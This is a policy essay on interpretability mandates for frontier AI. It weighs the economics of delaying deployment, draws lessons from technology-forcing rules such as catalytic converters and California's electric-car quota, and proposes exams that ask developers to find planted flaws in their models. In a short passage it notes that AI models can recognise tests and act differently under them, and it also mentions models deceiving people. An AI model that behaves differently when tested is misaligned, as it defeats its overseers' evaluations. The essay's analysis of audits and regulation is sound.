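Even unlimited wealth doesn't justify a large risk if utility has a ceiling. When *γ* is 2 and today's consumption is 1, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/*c*. Utility is 6 now and could never exceed 7, however rich people became. Unlimited wealth would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

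Jones points out that lower death rates are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so their value, unlike that of extra income, doesn't fade as people get richer. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life expectancy and changed nothing else, people who didn't discount the future should accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. This is why Bostrom's thresholds are so high, and why delaying medical advances matters far more in this comparison than losing trillions of dollars in output.

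Jones's simple model leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model to cover pauses in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his pause results, and the corrected results favour pausing in some cases.

### The value of waiting for information

Waiting can also be worthwhile because it lets people learn more before making a choice they can't undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this is a reason to delay even for someone who doesn't mind risk. They studied projects such as building on wild land, which is hard to restore. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

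Suppose an AI model will bring benefits worth 100 if it's safe and do irreversible harm worth 900 if it's dangerous, and the chance that it's dangerous is 8%. Releasing it now is worth 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 900 = 20 on average, which is better than never releasing it. Now suppose that a test next year will show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and that each year of waiting reduces the benefits by 10. Waiting for the test and releasing the model only if it's safe is worth 0.92 × 90 = 82.8 on average, about four times as much as releasing it now.

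This advantage disappears if either condition fails. If no test is coming, waiting a year and then releasing the model is worth only 10.8. If the harm is reversible, so that the developer can withdraw the model after it causes a harm of 90, releasing it now is worth 84.8.

With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the test arrives within about eight years. If the test would take three years and might never work, and the regulator would keep the model off the market if it failed, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 31%. A blind test for planted flaws would probably meet that threshold, but a strict understanding requirement could easily fall short of it.

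Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to the spread of AI through the economy. In their model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one that is more productive and improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if this disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming.

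Let *N* and *O* be a sector's output with the new and the old technology, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ their growth rates. Let *μ* be the chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, *η* the chance that the sector can't switch back, *D* the damage as a multiple of *N*, and *ρ* the discount rate. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

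*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the immediate gain. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology.

Suppose the new technology starts out 50% more productive and would do damage worth twice its output. Let *μ* start at 20%, with *λ* = 10%, *η* = 50%, *ρ* = 6%, *g*ₒ = 2% and *g*ₙ = 4%. The sector should then wait about 5.6 years before adopting the technology. If the chance of getting stuck is only 10%, the sector should adopt it at once.

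Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress can be a reason to wait longer. If *g*ₙ is 5% instead of 4%, the wait in this example rises to about 9.5 years. This is because the technology can do more damage as it becomes more productive, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

This supports caution, but not necessarily a ban on all releases. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage. Companies that ignore part of the harm to others will adopt it too fast, so regulators can help by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Requiring mechanistic understanding before deployment, by contrast, would treat all uses of a model alike.

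Their model also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. But some rare failures show up only in wide use, and a halt would delay learning about them as well as the harm they cause.

An understanding requirement would delay deployment until researchers can explain how the model works. A year that passes without such an explanation is not reassuring in the way that a year without a disaster is.

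Waiting can also have irreversible effects, since people who die during a delay can't benefit from what AI later makes possible. *Radical Optionality*, which argues for building governments' capacity to respond to AI, warns that acting too early could lock in badly designed rules. The value of keeping options open therefore favours a rule that legislators can easily change over one that is hard to repeal.

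### Counting future people

The comparison changes greatly if people who haven't been born yet count as much as people alive today. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if civilisation could last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would use up almost none of that time, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

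If the future lasts *F* years, all equally good, a delay of *T* years loses at most *T*/*F* of the future's value. When *F* is a billion, a 50-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 20 million. On this view, nearly any delay that makes AI safer is worthwhile, as long as the delay eventually ends.

One objection is that nobody is harmed by never being born. On a person-affecting view, which considers only how a choice affects existing people, the loss of future generations doesn't count against extinction. Bostrom adopted this view for his 2026 paper, so its conclusions don't contradict his conclusions from 2003, which addressed a different question.

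A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another pointed out that counting life-years leaves out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but thinks it may be one part of a reasonable view. The point about children is especially hard to dismiss because it gives even people who ignore distant generations a reason to worry about extinction.

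A second group would count future people but discount them. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a ten-year delay could lose up to 10% of the value of everything that follows, and a 50-year delay up to 39%. At 0.1%, the figures fall to 1% and 5%. Even a very small discount rate therefore raises the thresholds from one in millions back to whole percentage points. Many philosophers think it's wrong to value people less merely because they live later, but uncertainty about whether there will be a future has the same effect as discounting. If other dangers, such as nuclear war, gave humanity a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, it could expect to last only about 1,000 more years.

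*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) takes into account dangers other than AI, such as nuclear war. By Bostrom's account, the best time to deploy superintelligence in the model is when the benefit of further safety work has fallen to the level of this background risk. If the background risk is 0.1 percentage points a year, humanity should keep waiting as long as each year of delay reduces the risk from AI by more than that. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent from AI could be rational to accept.

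Taking the long view doesn't justify every pause, either. If humanity needs advanced AI to achieve most of its potential, never building it would be nearly as great a loss as extinction. A pause with a 2% chance of becoming permanent would then have to lower the risk of extinction by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. People who care most about future generations should therefore worry much more about whether a pause ends than about whether it lasts five years or 50.

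### When the wait has no end date

The results of all these models depend on how long the delay lasts, how much risk it removes and whose lives count. Most of the models assume that the length is known or that somebody can choose it. Neither is true of a delay that lasts until researchers understand the system, and this can turn a verdict for the requirement into one against it.

This follows from Bostrom's equation under a less optimistic assumption about medicine. Suppose AI would halve death rates, doubling the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 80. If there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone, launching it now gives people 72 years on average. Waiting five years to remove that risk entirely gives them 75.3, so the wait is worthwhile. Waiting more than about nine years would give them less than launching now.

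If displacement kept half of the risk in place, the same five-year wait would give people 71.8 years, slightly less than launching at once.

Now suppose there is no displacement, but researchers may never meet the condition, in which case people keep their present 40 years. Launching now is better if the chance of never meeting it is more than about 9%. With the illustrative 30% chance that a strict standard can't be met, the average falls to 64.7 years, even if researchers would otherwise succeed within five years. Repealing the requirement would reduce this loss but bring back the original risk.

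A higher risk can justify the rule again. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, launching now gives people only 60 years, so the rule is worthwhile even if there is a 30% chance that the wait never ends.

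## How past regulation forced technology that did not yet exist

How long mechanistic understanding would take depends partly on whether the rule gives companies a reason to hurry. Governments have sometimes set a deadline for an industry to meet a standard that no existing technology could meet. Economists call this technology-forcing regulation. In the United States, it put catalytic converters on most new cars within five years, but a fuel mandate of the same kind fell about 96% short of its target.

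### What a deadline adds

The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines a technology-forcing standard as an emissions limit that companies must meet within a set time, when the technology they need has worked in experiments or pilot projects but isn't yet in widespread commercial use.

A rule that forces new technology normally sets a measurable target, a deadline for meeting it, a penalty for missing it, and some way to extend the deadline if the target proves impossible. The regulator doesn't have to know how companies will meet the target, but it has to judge roughly what they could achieve. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, warn that without that judgment, the regulator may force companies to develop technology that is needlessly expensive or doesn't do the job.

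Under a deadline, companies can keep selling the old product until the date arrives, and the income pays for the research. A condition without a date, such as California's nuclear law, stops sales until it is met. Companies then have no date to prepare for, and if none of them can meet the condition, none falls behind its competitors, so only a company that expects to succeed has much reason to try.

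### The 1970 limits on car exhaust

Before 1970, American regulators mostly waited for a technology to exist before requiring it. In the 1950s a Los Angeles County supervisor wanted to require pollution-control devices on cars. The county's lawyers told him he couldn't until a satisfactory device was on the market, which gave car makers little reason to perfect one. In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay such devices, and they settled.

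In the Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970, Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) from the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxide from 1976. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor, accepted that this meant asking companies to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

Early catalytic converters existed before the new law. They pass exhaust over metals such as platinum, which help turn pollutants into less harmful gases. A history by the U.S. Department of Transportation traces the idea to research by car makers and chemical companies in the 1950s, and California approved some converters in 1964. But lead in petrol ruined the catalysts, and nobody had shown that one could last the 50,000 miles the law required.

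A manufacturer couldn't legally sell cars that failed the official test, and it could be fined up to $10,000 for each one it sold anyway. The head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the 1975 limits by only one year, and only if a company showed that it had tried in good faith to meet them and that the technology wasn't available.

### The fight over one extra year

Five manufacturers, including Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, asked for the extra year in the spring of 1972. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused. His agency had results from 500 test cars, and only one of them met the limits. None had run the full 50,000 miles, so the EPA predicted what the cars would emit by then:

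emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × *d*

where *d* is a deterioration factor. For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions the EPA used an average *d* of 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had told to study the question, used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams a mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 by the EPA's figure and 0.75 by the Academy's. The limit was 0.41.

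In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit told the EPA to reconsider its refusal to give manufacturers an extra year. The judges thought the agency's prediction was too unreliable to outweigh the manufacturers' actual tests. They also reasoned that wrongly refusing the extra year could damage an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs, while wrongly granting it would add only a little pollution.

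An EPA official, George Allen, had argued the reverse. If the agency refused an extension and turned out to be wrong, it could relax the limits later, but it could hardly tighten them again once companies had relied on an extension. The judges replied that relaxing the limits late would punish whichever company had done most to meet them. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and the controls of the time made cars perform worse. If Ford had prepared its factories for the strict limits and the EPA then relaxed them, Ford would have been left making cars that performed worse than its competitors' cars.

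In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the one-year extension, but he set temporary limits about half as high as those for 1974, and stricter ones in California that he expected to require catalytic converters. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so manufacturers could learn to mass-produce them without risking their whole output.

His reasons appear in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). By then the main worry was production. Six cars in General Motors' latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles. Three of them met the original limits and two came close. The EPA expected a 1975 car with a catalytic converter to cost about $160 more than a 1973 model. Ford's president, Lee Iacocca, had warned that requiring converters could shut the company down and put 800,000 people out of work.

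### When car makers met the targets

Ruckelshaus thought most cars sold outside California could meet the temporary limits without catalysts. Yet according to the National Research Council, 81% of all new cars in the 1975 model year had an oxidising catalyst, up from none the year before. Earlier controls had worsened fuel economy, and petrol prices had jumped after the oil embargo of late 1973. A converter let engineers tune the engine for mileage again, so it was probably worth fitting even where the law didn't require one.

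The original limits took much longer. Congress postponed them in 1974 and again in 1977, and the EPA postponed them in 1975, partly because it feared that catalysts would give off sulphuric acid. The hydrocarbon limit finally applied in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, five and six years late. By 1981 most new cars had a three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides. But Congress had loosened the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977, from 0.4 grams a mile to 1.0. It returned to 0.4 in 1994, 18 years after the original date.

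According to the National Academies, pollution from cars and light trucks still fell by 65% between 1970 and 2005, even though Americans drove them 160% more miles. That works out to 87% less pollution per mile, though later laws account for some of the drop.

Patents are the best evidence that the rules caused the inventions. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, examined patents for emission controls alongside the standards that Congress and regulators set from 1970 to 1998. They found that car makers and their suppliers both responded with more advanced technology. Taylor et al. (2005) similarly found that regulation of sulphur dioxide from power stations, and the expectation of it, prompted more invention than government research spending did.

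### Why converters arrived before airbags

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the exhaust limits with an airbag rule for the same companies. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed a rule that would in effect require airbags, and in 1970 it set a deadline of July 1973 for the front seats. Airbags didn't become compulsory for nearly 20 years.

Gerard and Lave argue that the difference came from who could delay the deadlines, not from cost or complexity. Car makers who wanted more than a short delay to the exhaust limits had to persuade Congress, while the safety regulator could postpone its own deadlines. Lobbying the safety regulator was therefore more likely to work, so companies had less reason to prepare for its rules.

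Lee and colleagues object that this treats the technology as a black box. Car makers had to develop both devices jointly with their suppliers, and one may have been harder to develop than the other. Two cases are too few to settle the matter. But the government postponed the exhaust limits four times as well, so making delays hard to get didn't prevent them.

### California's electric-car quota

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of large manufacturers' sales in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. General Motors had shown a promising prototype that January, but its lead-acid batteries gave it a range of roughly 100 miles at best. CARB reviewed the programme every two years (Collantes, *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*).

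When the board reviewed the rule in 1996, California had about 1,200 registered electric cars, according to CARB's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*. The board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002, signed agreements with seven manufacturers instead and kept the 10% target for 2003. In 1998 it weakened that target too, letting companies meet up to six of the ten percentage points with very clean cars that still had some emissions, according to Tech Insider. By 2001 it required between 4,450 and 15,450 zero-emission vehicles from 2003, according to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026). Car makers sued, a federal judge blocked the rule in 2002, and CARB rewrote it again.

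Electric cars and plug-in hybrids passed 10% of California's new-car sales in 2021, 18 years after the original deadline. The Daily Bruin (2025) reports that zero-emission vehicles reached 29.1% in the third quarter of 2025, although buyers were hurrying to claim a federal tax credit that ended that September.

It's hard to know how much of this California caused. Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) suggests the mandate may have prompted General Motors to build the EV1, a pioneering electric car, but the company later took the cars back and crushed most of them. Lithium-ion batteries first improved because people wanted better phones and laptops. Still, the mandate let specialist electric-car makers such as Tesla sell surplus credits to manufacturers that fell short of their quotas. In early 2013 Tesla earned $68 million from such sales and reported its first quarterly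 profit, of $11 million.

*Complexity and Anticipatory Socio-Behavioral Assessment of Government Attempts to Induce Clean Technologies*, a critical review of this mandate and two others, calls them "at best" partial successes and argues that governments should use such mandates only as a last resort. That criticism seems fair when applied to California's timetable. But because CARB reviewed the rule instead of abandoning it, it still had a mandate in force when the batteries were ready.

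### A fuel that refiners couldn't buy

Congress was less lucky with cellulosic biofuel, which is made from grass, wood and crop waste instead of corn kernels. A 2007 law required fuel suppliers to use 100 million gallons in 2010, 500 million in 2012 and 16 billion in 2022. The chemistry worked in laboratories and pilot plants, but nobody was making the fuel commercially yet.

The law also required the EPA to cut each year's requirement to the amount it expected producers to make. For 2011 the agency cut it from 250 million gallons to about 6 million, but producers made less than that. Refiners paid nearly $7 million for credits in place of fuel that didn't exist. In 2012 producers made roughly 20,000 gallons. In January 2013 the D.C. Circuit struck down the EPA's 2012 figure because the agency had deliberately favored a high estimate to encourage production. The judges noted that the rule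 put pressure on refiners, although other companies had the expertise to make the fuel.

By 2022 the EPA required only 630 million gallons of cellulosic fuel. Nearly all of that was gas from landfills and farms, which the agency began counting as cellulosic in 2014. Several companies that tried to make liquid fuel had closed their plants or gone bankrupt.

| Rule | Original target | Position at the original date | When the target was met |
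|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | 90% cut by 1975 | Temporary limits, about 83% below uncontrolled cars | 1980 and 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams a mile by 1976 | Limit of 3.1 grams | 1994 |
| California's electric cars | 10% of sales by 2003 | Far below 1% for battery cars | 2021, counting plug-in hybrids |
| Cellulosic biofuel | 16 billion gallons by 2022 | 630 million required | Not met |

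### What made the difference

The catalytic converter was much closer to production than the other technologies. By 1973 engineers had cars that met the limits and needed to build ten million of them. Biofuel companies had a process that worked on a small scale but cost too much on a large one, and electric car makers needed a better battery. A deadline seems to work best in the last stage of development, when money and effort can solve most of the remaining problems. Complete reverse engineering of a frontier model is nowhere near that stage.

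It also matters that measurement is cheap and trusted. Anyone with the right equipment could put a car on rollers and measure its emissions in grams per mile, so the 1972 dispute was about predicting future cars, and new test results had settled much of it by the next year. But even a good test can be cheated. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official test and cut their emissions only while it was running. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. AI models raise the same difficulty when they recognise tests, which they can do without being programmed to.

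Competing suppliers helped the EPA find out what was possible. Companies such as Engelhard and Corning wanted to sell catalysts or their components, so they had a reason to show that the technology worked. Two suppliers warned against rushing into mass production, and Ruckelshaus gave their warnings extra weight because a delay would cost them sales. Honda and the maker of Mazda cars were also about to sell engines that could meet strict limits without a catalyst. The hearings gave everyone involved, including regulators and rival firms, access to much of this knowledge. Vinsel studies this process in *Establishing the State of the Art*.

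### Threats that governments won't carry out

The law let the EPA stop the sale of new cars that broke the limits. But the judges in the 1973 case wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised" against the whole industry, and Muskie had said that Congress would step in first. The maximum fine was $10,000 a car, so fines on ten million cars could have reached $100 billion, far more than the companies could have paid.

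Suppose that research costs a company *R* and has a chance *s* of producing a technology that meets the standard. Let *F* be the penalty for missing the deadline, and *q* the chance that the government imposes it. The research is worth paying for only if

*sqF* > *R*

If the research costs $500 million (*R*) and has a 50% chance of success (*s*), and the penalty is a shutdown that would cost $50 billion, a company that sees only a 1% chance of a shutdown would save $250 million on average by doing the research. That is less than the research costs, so the company should still do nothing. If the penalty were instead a $2 billion fine that the company was 80% sure of paying, the research would save it $800 million on average and be worth doing. A harsher penalty can therefore lead to less research if governments are too afraid to impose it.

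The chance of enforcement also depends on what other companies do. If General Motors meets the standard and Chrysler doesn't, regulators can punish Chrysler without depriving the country of cars. If every company fails, regulators probably can't punish anyone, which gives companies a reason to hold back together, as the Department of Justice had accused car makers of doing. *Regulator credibility* describes an earlier suggestion by Gerard and Lave that Chrysler may have avoided investing because it doubted that the EPA would enforce the law, while Ford and General Motors spent heavily.

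The doubts were reasonable. In the summer of 1977, carmakers were preparing to build 1978 models that didn't meet the emissions limits for that model year. Congress changed the law in August, before the EPA had to decide whether to fine them.

In the same law, Congress set a smaller penalty for heavy trucks. A manufacturer whose engines miss a new limit can sometimes keep selling them by paying a fee on each one. The EPA sets the fee to cancel any advantage over rivals that complied, and raises it over time. The truck maker Navistar used this option in 2012, when the initial fee was up to $1,919 an engine, and soon switched to the technology its competitors were using. Regulators can collect a fee like that because an industry can survive it. But the fee leaves the product on the market, which is tolerable for a somewhat dirtier truck and much less so for a product that might cause an irreversible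 disaster.

If no AI developer could explain its models by a legal deadline, the regulator would have to extend the deadline or stop all new releases. Stopping them would create the de facto moratorium that the deadline was supposed to help developers avoid. The threat to stop releases might be more believable than it was for cars, because people could keep using the AI models already on sale. But the more willing a government is to carry out that threat, the more likely a missed deadline is to halt new releases.

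## Designing an interpretability mandate that could be met

A legal deadline could speed up interpretability research without risking an indefinite pause, but only if developers have a realistic chance of meeting the target and the law specifies what happens if they miss it. The target would have to be far more modest than complete reverse engineering.

### Does interpretability suit a deadline?

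Deadlines have worked best when the technology was nearly ready. Detecting planted flaws is the only plausible target for a mandate that is close to that stage, since researchers already run such tests.

When car exhaust was regulated, suppliers who wanted to sell catalysts helped the regulator learn what was possible. Interpretability has suppliers too, such as Goodfire, but they can do little without access to the models' internals. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) complained that closed American models had pushed research on reasoning models towards China's DeepSeek R1. They recommend a system in which outsiders run their own code on a model's internal calculations while the developer keeps the parameters private. McGrath is Goodfire's chief scientist, so his company would benefit. If a mandate required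 such access, the regulator could hear from people outside the companies it regulates.

Measurement is the hardest condition to meet, because understanding has no standard unit like the grams per mile used for vehicle emissions. Orgad and colleagues describe early interpretability benchmarks, including one that compares ways of locating circuits, but nobody has agreed on a score that would count as understanding a model.

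### What a law could measure

The simplest target is a detection rate on planted flaws. An outside examiner would train a hidden flaw into some copies of the developer's model, mix them with clean copies, and ask the developer what, if anything, was wrong with each one.

A developer could pass this exam without understanding its model, since behavioural testing worked best in AuditBench. It could also compare each copy's parameters with the original's to see what the examiner had changed, but that method wouldn't work on a flaw that arose in ordinary training. The examiner could guard against such comparisons by retraining the clean copies too, on harmless material. A developer that knew the flaws the examiner usually used could build a detector for just those, so the examiner would have to keep inventing new ones.

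The exam could also test understanding by requiring the developer to name the parts of the network responsible for each flaw. The examiner would switch those parts off and check that the flaw disappeared while everything else still worked. That's harder to fake, but it may not make the public much safer, because a developer that finds a flaw can often fix it by retraining the model, without knowing which parts caused it. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and retraining often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

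A law could instead require developers to explain a given share of what a model does. The examiner would replace part of the network with the developer's explanation of it and measure how much worse the model became at predicting text. Let *L* be the original model's average error, *L*ₑ the error with the explanation in place, and *L*₀ the error with that part of the network switched off. The share explained is

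(*L*₀ − *L*ₑ)/(*L*₀ − *L*)

Suppose *L* is 2 and *L*ₑ is 2.5. If the developer switches the part off by setting its activity to zero, *L*₀ might be 10, and the explanation scores 94%. If the developer instead freezes the activity at its average level, *L*₀ might be only 4, and the same explanation scores 75%. A developer that could choose the method would choose the one that did more damage, because it gives the higher score.

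The examiner could fix the method in advance, but a worse problem is that an average can obscure rare mechanisms. A mechanism that acts on one prompt in a million adds almost nothing to the average error, so a developer could explain 99.9% of a model by this measure and leave out the only dangerous part.

Predicting what a model will do in new situations is a better test of understanding. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from OpenAI. The researchers trained a weight-sparse model on Python code and studied how it decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The model averaged a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. That average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed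 in the same way.

In an exam of this kind, the examiner's staff would use the developer's explanation to predict the model's behaviour on inputs chosen afterwards. They couldn't have access to the model, because anyone who can run it can see what it does without an explanation. They would also need to know how well they could predict its behaviour from ordinary test results alone. If they were right 95% of the time without the explanation and 97% with it, the explanation would have removed 40% of their errors.

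A developer could cheat by running the model on millions of inputs and presenting the patterns it found as a mechanism. The examiner could catch this only by testing inputs unlike any the developer had tried. The exam would also be slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, in models far smaller than commercial ones. Prediction would be the best target in the long run, but a law passed soon would have to start with detection.

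### A worked example

A law passed in 2027 could test whether developers can find planted flaws. For each new frontier model, an independent body would prepare 100 flawed copies and 100 clean ones. To release the model without restrictions, the developer would have to find enough flaws to demonstrate the required detection rate with 95% confidence, while wrongly flagging no more than five clean copies. The date and rates are illustrative.

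| In force from | Detection rate to demonstrate | Flaws to find out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 50% | 59 |
| January 2031 | 75% | 83 |
| January 2033 | 90% | 96 |

The last stage is stricter than it looks, because a developer with a true detection rate of 95% would fail more often than it passed, and would need a true rate of about 98% to be fairly sure of passing. Unlimited retakes would make the stage more lenient. A developer with a true rate of exactly 90% would have a 2.4% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 21% chance of passing at least once in ten. The law should therefore limit retakes or combine their results.

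*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a more flexible scheme, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. While a model is in training, the regulator would list what the developer must demonstrate before release, and the developer would plan experiments to demonstrate each item. This would suit unusual models better than a fixed exam, but it would give companies more to bargain over. *Certified Safe* lists designing reliable experiments as one of the scheme's main challenges.

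A low first stage makes sense because the early exams will probably be poor. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that research on AI risks could easily take decades to mature, so companies and governments should adopt rough practices early and keep improving them. The examiner could likewise revise the exam every year, but the deadlines should stay fixed because companies that expect them to move have less reason to prepare.

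### What happens when developers miss the target

Suppose in January 2031 the best developer finds 70 flaws out of 100. The law allows one extra year at each stage for developers that have tried in good faith. To qualify, a developer must publish its failed results, open its model to outside toolmakers and let auditors check what it spent on the problem. A year later, still no developer has passed.

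A review date wouldn't be enough to restart releases. California's energy commission reported on time in 1978, but the state's ban on new nuclear plants is still in force. A waiver would let an official approve a model that didn't meet the mandate, but the official might never grant one for fear of being blamed if the model caused harm.

A sunset clause would end the rule on a set date unless legislators renewed it. But after that date companies could release models without any check, and if the date is close, they may find it cheaper to wait than to do the research.

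The most useful clause would let a developer that missed the interpretability target rely on other safety evidence. The developer could still offer its model through a monitored service, without publishing the weights. It would have to pass behavioural tests, show that its monitoring and containment could withstand attack, and limit the number of users.

The fallback route has to earn the developer less than passing would. Suppose a model would bring in $10 billion with an unrestricted release and $7 billion under the fallback. Research with a 50% chance of meeting the target is then worth up to $1.5 billion to the company. If both routes brought in $10 billion, the research would be worth nothing to it.

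The law also needs a time limit for the examiner, since slow reviews alone can halt deployment. According to *Certified Safe*, the American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, which many people considered too weak. If the examiner missed the deadline, a more cautious AI law could let the developer use the fallback without granting full approval.

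If the law also expired at the end of 2036, it would restrict releases for at most eight years. That would be a heavy burden, but not an indefinite halt. The law would also give less protection than a halt. If officials had evidence that a model could cause an irreversible disaster, they would need a separate power to block it, such as the one Amodei proposes.

### Building models that are easier to understand

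Developers might also meet a target by making the models easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues forced most of the connections in their models to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest model. This left each neuron with only a few connections for a researcher to trace. The circuits for a set of simple coding tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which chose the right quotation mark to close a piece of text, needed only nine connections.

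For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. A larger model can recover some of the lost ability, but Gao and colleagues call such models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Barez and colleagues reported in November 2026 that training models this way still took much more computing power than ordinary training, and that researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the number in a trillion-parameter model.

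Later work is somewhat more encouraging. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can individually explain a substantial share of the nonzero parameters in sparse models, which they can't do for ordinary models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons are active at once instead of removing connections, and reports that making the network moderately wider can offset the lost performance. Gao and colleagues have early results from training a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one, which could help explain existing models.

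The company Guide Labs has tried a cheaper approach with an eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model routes its output through a layer of human-readable concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The model's score for each possible next word is a sum of contributions, so a user can see how much each concept added and increase or reduce its effect.

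By the company's own figures, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar open models trained with two to 16 times as much computing power. In tests across a thousandfold range of computing power, the performance penalty from adding the concepts didn't grow with scale.

That's a small sacrifice, but the result is only a partial explanation. The concept layer sits near the end of the network, so it shows which concepts led to a word but not how the rest of the network produced those concepts. Some information also bypasses the named concepts. A company could therefore score well on the share of output explained and still not know why its model had deceived someone.

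A mandate could make developers more willing to adopt such designs. *Certified Safe* says that the computing power used in training has grown more than fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a design that needed twice the computing power would set a developer back six months, and one that needed ten times as much would set it back 20 months. A company with a lead of a few months wouldn't accept a 20-month delay alone. It might if all its rivals had to follow the same rule, but foreign competitors probably wouldn't have to.

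### Creating demand without a ban

Governments can also reward understanding without stopping any releases. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that American agencies prefer interpretable systems for high-stakes work. When comparing bids, agencies would count poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. The memo also proposes agreements in which agencies would attack AI systems to find weaknesses, which interpretability researchers would then try to fix.

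The purchasing plan depends on ranking systems by how well people understand them, which FAS admits is difficult. But a bad ranking would do less harm in purchasing than in a ban, because an agency that bought the wrong system wouldn't keep other systems off the market.

FAS also suggests grants, tax credits, prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once someone develops it. A prize suits a problem with a clear test, such as finding 90 out of 100 planted flaws. The government pays only for success and doesn't have to choose the method. A $50 million prize would mean little to a company that spends over $1 billion a year on research, but it could attract university teams if they had access to the models.

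Spending requirements would apply directly to the large companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes making them devote a share of their computing power to safety research, starting at around 5% and rising to perhaps 25%. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from ordinary product research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. They would then have less reason to disguise product research as safety work, because their competitors could use it.

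AI Futures Project acknowledges that publication also has a drawback, since companies might keep their newest models out of the experiments to protect their secrets. Those are the models that most need explaining. Still, a company can always comply with a spending rule, however slowly the science moves, so the rule can't turn into a pause. Its weakness is that companies meet it by spending the money, whether or not the research succeeds.

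Disclosure is the cheapest option and probably the weakest. It would help companies copy one another's methods, but they could write their reports to make themselves look good. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and another for its own use. Anthropic itself says in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient".

Purchasing, prizes and research funding could all start now, before anyone has agreed on an exam. They would also help pay for the research needed to design one.

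### Incentives and objections

The power to block a model gives its developer a much stronger reason to improve safeguards than any of these measures. If a new model would earn $1 billion a month, safety work that ended a block two months sooner would be worth $2 billion to the company. AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for a legal limit on risk. It argues that the limit would give companies a reason to choose safer designs, even ones ten times less efficient, and would let them move faster when they had strong evidence of safety.

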